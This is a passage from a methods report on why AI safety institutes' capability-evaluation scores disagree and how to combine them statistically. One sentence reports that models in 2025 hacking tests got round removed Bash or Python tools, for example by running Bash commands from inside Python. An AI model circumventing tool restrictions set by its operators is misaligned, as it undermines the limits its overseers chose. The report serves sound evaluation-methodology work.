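The larger difference is in what the trials measured. A novice may learn the next step from a model and still contaminate the cells. Both results could be correct if AI is much better at supplying answers than at helping people carry out the work. Hong and colleagues interpret the contrast between their trial and computer-based tests this way. Their participants also had trouble getting accurate answers for one of the tasks, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

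One of Zhang's tasks, a long virology design problem, is close to the subject of Hong's trial, and AI didn't help participants with it. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as similar. They had given every participant the most important scientific paper, which probably reduced the benefit of having a model, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the choice of task accounts for some of the gap.

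The trials therefore disagree only in part. They give different answers to the broad question of how much AI helps a novice in biology, but they estimate different quantities. A safety case should treat Hong's trial as evidence about whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and Zhang's as evidence about whether a novice could get the knowledge. Neither trial shows how closely a second team could reproduce the other's result. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer, which is far too few to check an estimate of 1.42.

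### A developer and two governments assess DeepSeek

For a safety case, the most useful comparison would be between results from a developer and an outsider who ran the same dangerous-capability test on the same model. Very few such pairs have been published for 2026 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from a Chinese company, comes fairly close, because its developer and two government institutes all published results showing how far it trailed the leading models.

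CAISI (2026) calculates that DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with leading American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and first reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. Because the scores matched, most of the difference probably came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private, against 60% for Opus. On CAISI's hacking test it scored 32%, against 46% for Opus, though CAISI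 estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks. DeepSeek had not reported results on PortBench or the hacking test.

CAISI combined its benchmarks into a single scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. With 95% confidence, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27. The gap is about seven times either margin of error, yet the two models had looked about equal on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI had committed to its selection of tests before seeing the results.

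The three lags measure different things. DeepSeek's comes from benchmarks that the company chose, CAISI's covers five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and AISI's covers only hacking. AISI's "4 to 7 months" also describes two models, so it isn't an uncertainty interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparisons like this will probably remain difficult. An outside evaluator has good reason to keep its tasks private, since a model that has seen them in training may score too well. But a developer can't run tasks it doesn't have, so private tests, which are the hardest to game, are also the least likely to produce two comparable scores.

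### Why the scores differ

Seven causes explain most of these gaps, and they often act together. Unless evaluators record the causes, a gap looks like disagreement about the model.

- Version: evaluators may receive different checkpoints, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Even with an open model, they may use different quantizations, which are compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. The 2024 exercise also lists hardware and cloud hosting as possible causes.
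- Access: Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. An evaluator without such an agreement has to wait for the public release, when the model may have changed.
- Safeguards: developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Avcıoğlu. An evaluator with the public version may record a refusal as a failure. Zhang and colleagues gave refusals a score of zero when they tested models on their own on the virology design problem, so those scores mix what a model can do with what it is willing to do.
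- Tools: when the institutes took away the Bash or Python tool in the 2025 hacking tests, the models usually found a way round it, such as running Bash commands from inside Python. This was expensive. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. With a tight token limit, the missing tool could have looked like a missing skill.
- Elicitation: the person using the model matters as well as the prompt. On one molecular biology benchmark in Zhang's trial, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3%. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine their methods as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.
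- Tasks: in the 2025 exercise, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench with the same prompt, although both consist of capture-the-flag exercises. Tasks can also be faulty. AISI reports that the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.
- Scoring: evaluators may count partial success, repeated attempts or cheating differently, and they may use different graders. In the part of the 2025 exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were more lenient.

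## How can one tell disagreement from imprecision?

Once evaluators have recorded their conditions, a reader can compare their scores in four steps:

1. Check that the estimands match.
2. Convert the intervals to the same scale and confidence level.
3. See whether the intervals are nested, overlapping or disjoint.
4. Measure imprecision and disagreement separately, and test whether chance could explain the gap.

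The order matters. A mistake in either of the first two steps can create a disagreement that isn't there or hide one that is.

### The same quantity in the same units

Measurement scientists had this problem long before AI evaluators did. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) studies the width of the lines on computer chips. A line's width often varies with height, so one instrument may report the width at a particular height while another reports an average, and both results are called "linewidth". National measurement institutes therefore try to agree on a definition before they compare results.

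"Success rate on hacking tasks" is just as ambiguous, since it depends on the token budget and on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. If the logs were kept, the evaluators can often rescore one evaluator's runs using the other's counting rule, or cut the longer runs off at the smaller token budget. If they can't, the gap between the scores does not measure disagreement.

Confidence levels are easier to convert. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and a 90% interval extends 1.645. A 90% interval of 30–50% therefore becomes a 95% interval of about 28–52%. With few attempts, or with scores close to 0% or 100%, recalculating both intervals from the numbers of attempts and successes is safer. The intervals should also cover the same sources of variation, such as random differences between runs and the choice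 of tasks.

Whether two results appear to disagree can depend on the measure used to compare them. Suppose AI help doubles novices' success rate in two trials, from 5% to 10% in one and from 20% to 40% in the other. The ratio is the same in both trials, but the gains are 5 and 20 percentage points. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers, that an inappropriate measure can create apparent disagreement in this way. They also recommend checking for data errors first, since entering the wrong kind of margin can make every interval far too narrow.

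### Nested, overlapping or disjoint

Engineers classify experts' estimates in a similar way. De Cooman and Troffaes (2004), in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, call a set of intervals consistent if at least one value lies in all of them, and conflicting if none does. Their experts state firm bounds, so conflicting intervals cannot all be correct. Anyone who bet according to all the bounds could lose money whatever the true value was.

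Two evaluators' 95% intervals can be disjoint by chance even when both measure the same true rate, but this is rare. If their standard errors are equal and their errors are independent, it happens only about 0.6% of the time.

With three or more evaluators, it is enough to check whether each pair of intervals overlaps. If every pair of intervals on a line overlaps, all of them share a point, so a conflict means at least one pair does not overlap. The evaluators in that pair should compare logs first.

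### Measuring the two quantities

The class gives no indication of size. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, proposes simple measures of both imprecision and disagreement, based on variances. Suppose each of K evaluators reports a lower end L and an upper end U, with a midpoint M halfway between them. For each evaluator k:

- **Imprecision, A**, is the average over evaluators of [(Lₖ − Mₖ)² + (Uₖ − Mₖ)²] / 2. This is the average squared half-width.
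- **Disagreement between midpoints, C1**, is the average over evaluators of (Mₖ − M̄)², where M̄ is the mean of the midpoints.
- **Disagreement between endpoints, C2**, is the average over evaluators of [(Lₖ − L̄)² + (Uₖ − Ū)²] / 2, where L̄ is the mean of the lower ends and Ū is the mean of the upper ends.

In the nested pair, A reports 10–70% and B reports 30–50%. The half-widths are 30 and 10 points, so imprecision is (900 + 100) / 2 = 500. Both midpoints are 40%, so C1 is 0. The lower ends, 10 and 30, are each 10 points from their mean, and so are the upper ends, 70 and 50. C2 is therefore 100.

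| Pair | Intervals | Imprecision, A | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 10–70%, 30–50% | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Overlapping | 10–50%, 30–70% | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Disjoint | 0–30%, 40–90% | 425 | 625 | 650 |

These figures are in squared percentage points. For the disjoint pair, their square roots are about 21 points for imprecision and 25 points for C1.

The nested and overlapping pairs have the same four endpoints, 10, 30, 50 and 70, whose variance is 500. A and C1 always add up to this variance. In the nested pair, all 500 comes from variance within the evaluators' ranges, while in the overlapping pair 400 comes from within the ranges and 100 from the difference between them.

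C2 does not divide the total in this way, because it equals C1 plus the variance of the half-widths. A already depends on the widths, so adding A and C2 counts part of the difference in widths twice. This variance is 100 for the nested pair, whose half-widths are each 10 points from their mean of 20, and 25 for the disjoint pair, whose widths differ slightly. The overlapping intervals have equal widths, so C1 and C2 are the same.

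Smithson also describes versions that use plain distances instead of squares. With these, imprecision is 20 points for all three pairs because their average half-widths are equal. The nested pair has the highest A in the table only because squaring gives extra weight to its one wide interval, so small differences in A mean little.

### The same midpoint with different widths

Whether the nested intervals reflect a disagreement depends on why their widths differ. If A made fewer attempts than B, they don't disagree, and A would adopt something close to B's interval after seeing B's data. Smithson makes a similar point about data sets of different sizes. He once saw a bank's stakeholders decide that nested estimates should not count as disagreeing, but most volunteers in his experiment thought they did.

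But suppose both evaluators made 100 attempts and got 40 successes. The textbook formula gives each of them an interval of roughly 30–50%, so A must have widened its interval for some other reason. It may have allowed for the choice of tasks, or doubted the grader. The evaluators then agree about the score but disagree about how far to trust it, and more attempts won't resolve that. C1 would not detect this disagreement. C2 would, but it would also be 100 if A had simply made fewer attempts. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the evaluators publish how many attempts they made and which sources of uncertainty their intervals include.

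### Could chance explain the gap?

Two evaluators with identical methods will rarely get identical scores, so C1 is usually above zero even when they don't really disagree. With intervals as wide as those in the overlapping pair, chance alone would produce an average C1 of about 52. The observed C1 of 100 is higher, but not remarkably so.

Cochran's Q makes the comparison formal. It takes each evaluator's distance from the weighted average score, squares it, divides it by that evaluator's squared standard error, and adds up the results. Precise scores count for more in the average. With two evaluators whose scores are y₁ and y₂ and whose standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the formula reduces to:

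Q = (y₁ − y₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

For the disjoint pair, the standard errors are 15 / 1.96 = 7.65 and 25 / 1.96 = 12.76, and the best estimates are 50 points apart. Q is therefore 50² / (7.65² + 12.76²), or 11.3. If the evaluators differed only by chance, Q would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. That cut-off depends on the degrees of freedom (the number of evaluators minus one), and rises to 5.99 for three evaluators and 7.81 for four.

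Two other statistics describe the size of the excess. I² is (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q, or zero if that is negative, and estimates what share of the variation in scores is due to something other than chance. Between-evaluator variance, τ², is in squared percentage points, so its square root τ is easier to read. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, note that the usual methods of estimating τ² all give the same answer when there are only two results:

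τ² = [(y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²] / 2

A negative result counts as zero. The next table shows the results of these formulas for the three invented pairs and for the 2024 British and American scores for Llama. The Llama results use the final GSM8K scores and treat the institutes' "±" as one standard error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if chance were the only cause.

| Pair | Gap in points (95% interval) | Q | p-value | I² | τ, points |
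|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0 (−32 to 32) | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Overlapping | 20 (−8 to 48) | 1.9 | 0.17 | 48% | 10 |
| Disjoint | 50 (21 to 79) | 11.3 | 0.0008 | 91% | 34 |
| GSM8K | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | 4.2 | 0.04 | 76% | 1.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 9.4 (8.4 to 10.4) | 353 | Below 0.0001 | 99.7% | 6.6 |

The SQuAD result rules out chance, which is no surprise given that the institutes had deliberately used different prompts.

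I² needs careful interpretation because it measures disagreement relative to imprecision, so a small gap between precise scores can make it high. The GSM8K scores are precise and differ by only 1.6 points, yet the rough guide from Deeks and colleagues would put their I² in the top category, "considerable" (75% or more). Unlike I², τ gives the size of the disagreement in points. Here it is about 1 point, which would rarely matter in a safety case.

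These calculations assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. The British and American teams used the same GSM8K questions, so if the questions happened to be easy, both scores would be too high. Subtracting one score from the other cancels such shared errors, so the true standard error of the gap is smaller than the formula gives. If the two institutes' errors had a correlation of 0.5, Q would be about 8.3 instead of 4.2. Evaluators who share tasks should therefore compare results task by task.

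### Dark uncertainty

Measurement scientists use the term "dark uncertainty" for the spread in results that stated uncertainties don't explain. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared the uncertainties that chemical laboratories calculated for their methods with the spread of results between laboratories, and found that the calculated uncertainties tended to be substantially smaller.

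The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) describes an exercise in which laboratories measured the lead in a sample of tuna. Based on the laboratories' own uncertainty estimates, their results should have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as large. The committee suggests that chemists overlook some sources of error and may also unconsciously prefer evidence that makes their methods look precise. Competition makes this worse, because customers tend to choose the laboratory that claims the smallest uncertainty.

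Laboratories that based their uncertainty on repeating the measurement under their own conditions were the most likely to be wrong by far more than they had stated. Many AI evaluators do the same when they calculate an interval from repeated runs with one harness. The chemistry results are a good reason to expect some dark uncertainty in AI testing, though they don't show how large it is.

τ can also vary from test to test. *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024) allows for this by estimating a separate laboratory-to-laboratory variance for each test. In the Llama scores, τ was 1.0 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on SQuAD for the same two institutes. So an evaluator can't measure τ on a convenient benchmark and assume the same value applies to hacking tests.

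As Dixson and colleagues point out, comparing instruments cannot reveal an influence that affects all of them, so an estimate of zero for τ does not rule out an error that all the evaluators share.

### Overlap is not agreement

Two evaluators' results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so it is unsafe to treat overlap as agreement, as people often do. The 95% intervals for the GSM8K scores overlap slightly, yet Q is above the 5% cut-off.

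Two evaluators' confidence intervals are disjoint only if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of their margins of error. Requiring this is too strict, because chance is unlikely to make one score far too low and the other far too high. The margin of error for the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If each score has a margin of 10 points, a gap is statistically significant from about 14 points, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 20.

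More seriously, wide intervals can hide a real disagreement. Suppose the two evaluators with overlapping intervals used different harnesses, and the model's true success rate was 30% with one and 50% with the other. Intervals as wide as theirs correspond to 20 to 24 independent attempts per evaluator. With so few attempts, the test would detect the 20-point difference only about 28% of the time. Each evaluator would need about 90 attempts for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

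In the nested pair, an extreme case, the best estimates are identical and Q is zero, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −32 to 32 points. The evaluators could have a real difference of 30 points that went undetected. The interval is therefore more informative than a statement that the evaluators "did not differ significantly". To support a claim that they agree to within, say, 10 points, the whole interval should lie between −10 and 10.

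Dixson and colleagues describe the same effect in chip measurement. In some comparisons, each method's stated uncertainty was large enough to obscure any dark uncertainty. In another, electron microscopy and X-ray scattering gave inconsistent results. As instruments improve and their stated uncertainties shrink, previously hidden differences account for more of the total uncertainty. AI evaluators who run more attempts should likewise expect to find more disagreement, even if their methods differ no more than before.

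### Too few evaluators

A safety case is unlikely to have more than two to four independent measurements of the same quantity. That is enough to detect a large disagreement, but not to estimate τ with any confidence.

Suppose the evaluators' own imprecision is negligible and the standard deviation of their scores is 10 points. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a standard deviation gives these 95% intervals for τ:

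| Evaluators | 95% interval for τ, points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 319 |
| 3 | 5.2 to 63 |
| 4 | 5.7 to 37 |
| 10 | 6.9 to 18 |

Some of the upper limits on τ exceed 50 points, the largest standard deviation that success rates can have. Data from only two evaluators don't usefully limit how much a third might differ. More attempts by the same two evaluators would not help, because τ measures variation between evaluators and there would still be only two.

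The estimate of τ is also often zero when the true value isn't. Friede and colleagues simulated pairs of small medical trials. With 25 patients in each trial, the estimate was zero 47% of the time when the true variation was substantial, and 29% of the time when it was large. It was also zero in four of their five examples from real drug trials, although they had reason to suspect differences between the trials. If two evaluators have the same standard error and τ is equal to it, the estimate will be zero about half the time.

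Deeks and colleagues therefore warn against treating a non-significant Q as evidence that results agree. Some analysts use a cut-off of p = 0.10 instead of 0.05, which detects more real disagreements but also produces more false alarms.

One proposed remedy, the Hartung-Knapp method, widens the interval around the average score to allow for uncertainty about τ. With two results, it replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.71. For the disjoint pair, this gives a margin of about 317 percentage points either side of the average, which is useless. For the nested pair, the margin is zero, because the method calculates it from the distance between the best estimates, which are identical. A modified version prevents this false precision, but its margin for the nested pair is about 60 percentage points. Cochrane recommends the method in its software only when there are more than two studies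 and the estimate of τ² is above zero.

A Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior judgement of how large τ is likely to be, usually gives more sensible results. Friede and colleagues suggest a prior in which small values are most likely but large ones are possible. For a model with a 40% success rate, evaluators one standard deviation below and above the average would be at about 32% and 48% if τ were at the prior's median, and at about 18% and 67% if it were at the upper end of the prior's 95% range.

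With only two evaluators, the result depends heavily on that initial judgement. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) notes that there is no consensus on how to choose such priors. Medical statisticians can use thousands of earlier meta-analyses to see how much trial results typically vary. AI evaluators have published far too few paired scores for that, so they would have to borrow a prior from another field or rely on judgement. Deeks and colleagues advise comparing the results of different methods when there are only two or three studies. For a Bayesian analysis, that should include trying more than one prior.

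Unlike medical reviewers, AI evaluators can often rerun the experiment. If A gets 15% and B gets 65%, each can run the other's set-up on the same model. If A also gets about 65% with B's tools, the evaluators can conclude that the tools explain most of the gap, even without a precise estimate of τ. If A still gets 15%, the cause is probably something neither evaluator wrote down, such as a different model version.

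If A adopts B's tools, the gap may disappear, but the evaluators would still have to establish whether those tools draw out a real ability or, for example, let the model find the answers by a route the rules forbid. Similarly, chip manufacturers sometimes add a fixed correction to one instrument's readings so that they match another's, but Dixson and colleagues point out that this does not show which readings were right.

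## What do the rules for combining intervals do?

Combining two evaluators' intervals into one requires a rule, and each rule contains an assumption about why the results differ. For the disjoint pair from the first section, where A reports 0–30% and B reports 40–90%, the common rules give pooled intervals with upper ends from 41% to 90%. The capability threshold in that example is 55%, so the choice of rule can determine whether the pooled interval crosses it.

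### Rules that use only the endpoints

The endpoint average gives 20–60% for all three pairs. Two other rules are the intersection, which keeps only the values in both intervals, and the envelope, which runs from the lowest endpoint to the highest. For the nested pair (10–70% and 30–50%), the intersection is 30–50% and the envelope is 10–70%. The overlapping pair (10–50% and 30–70%) gives the same results.

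The two pairs have the same four endpoints and differ only in which lower end goes with which upper end. All three rules give the same result for both pairs, because they combine the lower ends separately from the upper ends.

According to *Representation, Elicitation, and Aggregation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis* (Ferson and Kreinovich), the intersection is the natural choice when every interval is certain to contain the true value, but a 95% interval does not offer that certainty. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) show in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that the intersection of two exact 95% intervals contains the true value between 90% and 95% of the time, however the evaluators' errors are related. The envelope contains it at least 95% of the time but is typically too wide. The endpoint average contains it at least 90% of the time, because it includes every value that lies in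 both intervals. All of these guarantees fail if the evaluators are measuring different quantities.

The disjoint pair has no intersection, which Ferson and Kreinovich treat as a reason to review the data. An analyst could instead switch to the envelope whenever the intersection is empty, but Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, points out that this makes the result unstable. The rule would give 40–41% if A's upper end were 41%, but 0–90% if it were 39%.

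Adding evaluators can only narrow the intersection and widen the envelope. An evaluator who reports 0–100% has no effect on the intersection but makes the envelope useless.

With three or more evaluators, Gasparin and Ramdas propose a majority vote, which keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. With three 95% intervals, the result contains the true value at least 92.5% of the time and is never wider than the widest of the three. The result can be two or more separate intervals. If a third evaluator reported 20–60% alongside the disjoint pair, the majority vote would give 20–30% and 40–60%.

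### Weighting by precision

Inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to the more precise score. If the scores are y₁ and y₂ and their standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the formulas are:

- Weight of each score: w = 1/s²
- Pooled estimate: (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂) / (w₁ + w₂)
- Standard error of the pooled estimate: 1/√(w₁ + w₂)

The method assumes that both evaluators are measuring the same true value, that their errors are independent, and that their standard errors are right, and it works well when all three assumptions hold. In the nested pair, B's interval is a third as wide as A's, so B gets nine times the weight and the pooled interval is about 31–49%. If A made 10 attempts and B made 100, pooling all 110 attempts would give the same interval.

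For the overlapping pair, the result is 26–54%. For the disjoint pair, A gets 74% of the weight, the pooled estimate is 28%, and the interval is 15–41%. The disjoint pair includes the most alarming single result, B's 65%, but its pooled interval has the lowest upper end of the three. That interval overlaps B's range only from 40% to 41%.

The interval stays narrow because the formula for the standard error does not contain the scores, so the width would be the same if A and B had reported identical scores.

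Inverse-variance weighting also pulls the combined success rate towards the more reassuring result when one evaluator finds a low rate and the other a middling one. With a fixed number of attempts, the standard error is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a score of 15% looks more precise than one of 65%. If A and B had made the same number of attempts, pooling the attempts would give a success rate of 40%, but inverse-variance weighting would give 33%.

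It also rewards evaluators who leave out sources of error, since they report narrower intervals. Ferson and Kreinovich describe two opposite weighting policies. If the widths are trustworthy, a wide interval indicates a poor measurement and deserves less weight. But if equally capable evaluators tend to underestimate their errors, the one with the widest interval has probably accounted for them best and deserves more weight. If an analyst averages the endpoints of the disjoint pair with weights of three-quarters and one-quarter, favouring A's narrower interval gives 10–45%, and favouring B's wider one gives 30–75%.

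### Letting the evaluators differ

Random-effects pooling assumes that each evaluator, with its own tools and prompts, measures a somewhat different true rate, rather than one shared value. It also assumes that these rates vary around an average with variance τ², the between-evaluator variance. Each weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), so a large τ makes the weights more equal and the pooled interval wider.

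For the nested pair, the estimate of τ is zero, so the interval is still 31–49%. For the overlapping pair, the interval widens to 20–60%. For the disjoint pair, A's share of the weight falls from 74% to 52%, and the combined estimate is 39% ± 49 points, or 0–88% after removing the impossible values below zero. Even this interval treats τ as known, although two evaluators provide almost no information about it.

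The reading-comprehension scores from the 2024 joint exercise show the difference. On SQuAD 2.0, the British institute's score was 73.3 ± 0.4 and the American institute's was 82.7 ± 0.3, where "±" is assumed to mean one standard error.

| Method | Pooled score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One true value | 79.3 ± 0.24 | 78.8–79.8 |
| Random effects | 78.0 ± 4.7 | 69–87 |

The first interval is narrower than either institute's own interval, and it contains none of the three institutes' scores (Singapore's was 77.5). If both institutes had used four times as many questions, it would have been half as wide but still wrong. The random-effects interval would have barely changed, because nearly all of its width comes from the 9.4-point gap between their scores. When two evaluators are equally precise and the estimate of τ is above zero, the pooled standard error is half the gap between their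 scores.

The random-effects figure is less misleading, but it estimates the model's average score across a hypothetical population of evaluators whose prompts vary as much as these two evaluators' did. That average is little use to a reader who wants to know the model's best performance. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reconciled the scores differently, by reporting how performance was distributed across different ways of optimising the prompt. They found that this described the model's abilities and limits more fully.

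### Pooling probabilities

Opinion pools combine whole probability distributions, so they also show how likely each value is. We can apply them here by assuming that each interval is a 95% credible interval and that each evaluator's probabilities follow a bell curve around its best estimate.

A linear opinion pool averages the evaluators' probabilities. With equal weights, the central 95% of the pool is 15–65% for the nested pair, 13–67% for the overlapping pair and 2–86% for the disjoint pair. The pool's variance is the average of the evaluators' variances, which reflects imprecision, plus the variance of their best estimates, which reflects disagreement. For the disjoint pair, disagreement accounts for about 85% of the variance.

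The curve for the disjoint pair has two humps, one for each evaluator, with only about 2% of the probability between 30% and 40%. The interval "2–86%" alone doesn't show this. The linear pool also doesn't narrow when more evaluators add evidence for the same range. If ten evaluators with separate data all report 30–50%, the pool is still 30–50%, whereas inverse-variance weighting would narrow it to about 37–43%.

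A logarithmic opinion pool multiplies the probabilities instead. With two equally weighted evaluators, it multiplies the square roots of their curves and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%. For bell curves, this gives the same centre as inverse-variance weighting and an interval 1.4 times as wide. The attraction of this pool is that, if the evaluators agree on what new evidence means, updating each distribution before pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and updating afterwards. The linear pool generally lacks this property.

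A drawback of the logarithmic pool is that either evaluator can veto a value by considering it very unlikely. In the disjoint pair, A puts the chance that the success rate exceeds 55% close to zero, and B puts it at 78%. The linear pool gives 39%, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.2%. The logarithmic pool gives a higher chance, 7%, for the overlapping pair, even though the evidence of danger is weaker there.

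| Rule | Nested | Overlapping | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint average | 20–60% | 20–60% | 20–60% |
| Intersection | 30–50% | 30–50% | None |
| Envelope | 10–70% | 10–70% | 0–90% |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 31–49% | 26–54% | 15–41% |
| Random effects | 31–49% | 20–60% | 0–88% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 15–65% | 13–67% | 2–86% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 27–53% | 20–60% | 10–46% |

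Troffaes considers the linear pool the most reasonable choice for anyone who insists on single probabilities, because it is easy to use and works well in practice. People still dispute how to set its weights.

### Weights earned on known answers

One approach is to weight evaluators by their performance on test questions. In Roger Cooke's method, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts first answer questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert gets a calibration score, which measures how plausible the expert's record would be if the stated probabilities were right, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is too low. The experts' distributions are then combined in a linear pool, which is their weighted average.

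Calibration usually affects an evaluator's weight more than information does. Suppose A and B each give 95% intervals for 20 known quantities. B's intervals contain the true value 19 times, as expected, while A's contain it 15 times. In a simplified version of Cooke's test, B's calibration score is 1 and A's is about 0.003. A's information score could not make up for that difference, because it rises only with the logarithm of precision. The pool for the disjoint pair would then be almost identical to B's distribution. If their records were swapped, it would be almost identical to A's.

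*Combining Forecasts*, a paper on the British government's website, also prefers weights based on past performance, but adds that this requires enough earlier forecasts to compare with what happened. Some fields have too few. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, studied 16 experts' views on how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide and found no substitute for such a record in scoring their reliability.

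AI evaluators are at least partly better placed. They could estimate the success rates of older open models from a few attempts, and someone could then check the estimates with thousands more. That would test whether their intervals allow for chance, but not whether they had drawn out the model's best performance. Nobody knows what that is, even for an old model, so an evaluator with a weak harness could still get a perfect calibration score.

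Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, compared simple rules for combining intervals, using simulations and professionals' real forecasts. The best rule depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how dependent their forecasts were on one another.

### When evaluators share their errors

Two evaluators' errors are correlated if their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Shared tasks, software or limits on access can cause this. If a developer gives every evaluator a version of the model with some safeguards still switched on, all their scores may be too low.

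If the correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, the variance of the simple average of their scores is:

(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

For the overlapping pair, inverse-variance weighting gives an interval of 26–54% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0). The interval widens to 23–57% if ρ = 0.5. Any correlation above about 0.13 puts the upper end above the 55% threshold.

When ρ = 1, the standard error of the average is the average of the two standard errors, which gives the same interval as averaging the endpoints, 20–60%. Averaging endpoints therefore treats the two evaluators' errors as perfectly correlated, while inverse-variance weighting treats them as independent.

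If evaluators are equally precise and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, pooling any number of them gives a less precise estimate than pooling two independent ones. Ferson and Kreinovich note that averaging can't remove a systematic error that every measurement shares. They suggest putting bounds on the systematic error and using statistics only for the random error. If the evaluators with overlapping intervals might share an error of up to 5 points in either direction, on top of the independent errors in their intervals, the pooled interval would grow from 26–54% to about 21–59%.

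Correlation between evaluators' mistakes particularly weakens the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose two evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability that a model has. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5.

An analyst who knew ρ could choose weights that minimise the variance of the pooled estimate, but guessing ρ is risky. With ρ = 0.8, the best weights for the disjoint pair are 1.3 for A and −0.3 for B, and the pooled estimate is 0%, lower than either score. This makes sense if the errors usually go in the same direction and B's are larger, because B's much higher score then suggests that both scores are too high. But that reasoning depends entirely on the guess, and if B's score is higher because it used better tools, the pooled estimate is far too low.

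Ha-Duong handles shared evidence without estimating ρ. He sorts experts into schools of thought, combines views within each school without counting shared evidence twice, and then takes the union across schools, assuming that at least one school is right. In a rough version for AI, evaluators with similar harnesses would form a school. Suppose a third evaluator, C, uses the same harness as A and reports 5–35%. Intersecting A's and C's ranges and then taking the union with B's gives "5–30% or 40–90%", and adding ten more evaluators like C would not remove B's range.

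Under other rules, the result depends on how many evaluators agree. The endpoint average of all three intervals is 15–52%, so adding a near-copy of A brings the upper end below the threshold. Ferson and Kreinovich describe a rule for empty intersections that discards as few intervals as possible. Here it discards B and gives 5–30%, which doesn't show that B took part. Ha-Duong objects to counting supporters in this way, arguing that a scientific theory should be judged on its merits and not on how many people support it. The objection is weaker if the evaluators in the majority gathered separate evidence.

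### Leaving the estimates unpooled

Some theorists would keep a set of probabilities instead of combining them into one. For the disjoint pair, they would report the chance that the success rate exceeds 55% as "about 0% according to A, 78% according to B". The linear pool gives 39%, which neither evaluator believes and which a single unsure evaluator could also report. Troffaes argues that any method that uses a single probability distribution for each expert and for the result fails to represent conflict, and forces experts to give exact probabilities for things they know little about.

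The theory of imprecise probability gives lower and upper bounds for each probability, in this case 0% and 78%. This avoids false precision, but the bounds alone do not separate disagreement between evaluators from imprecision, since a single evaluator with very little data might give the same pair. To separate them, the set of probabilities must keep each evaluator's estimate and label it.

As a middle course, Troffaes develops a method that needs only rough statements about how far to trust each expert. He finds it slightly ridiculous to insist on exact weights when the experts' own probabilities are uncertain. Ferson and Kreinovich give a simpler version for intervals. If A's weight in the endpoint average can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the disjoint pair gives 16–66%. If the weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the result is the envelope, 0–90%.

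The main objection to leaving estimates unpooled is that a developer still has to decide what to do. Suppose it will release the model only if the chance of exceeding the threshold is below 10%. A's estimate is below 10% and B's is not, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when the estimates conflict. Under one such rule, it compares options by their worst expected outcome across the set of estimates. Under another, it rejects an option only if the same alternative is better on every estimate in the set, which here would leave both release and delay open.

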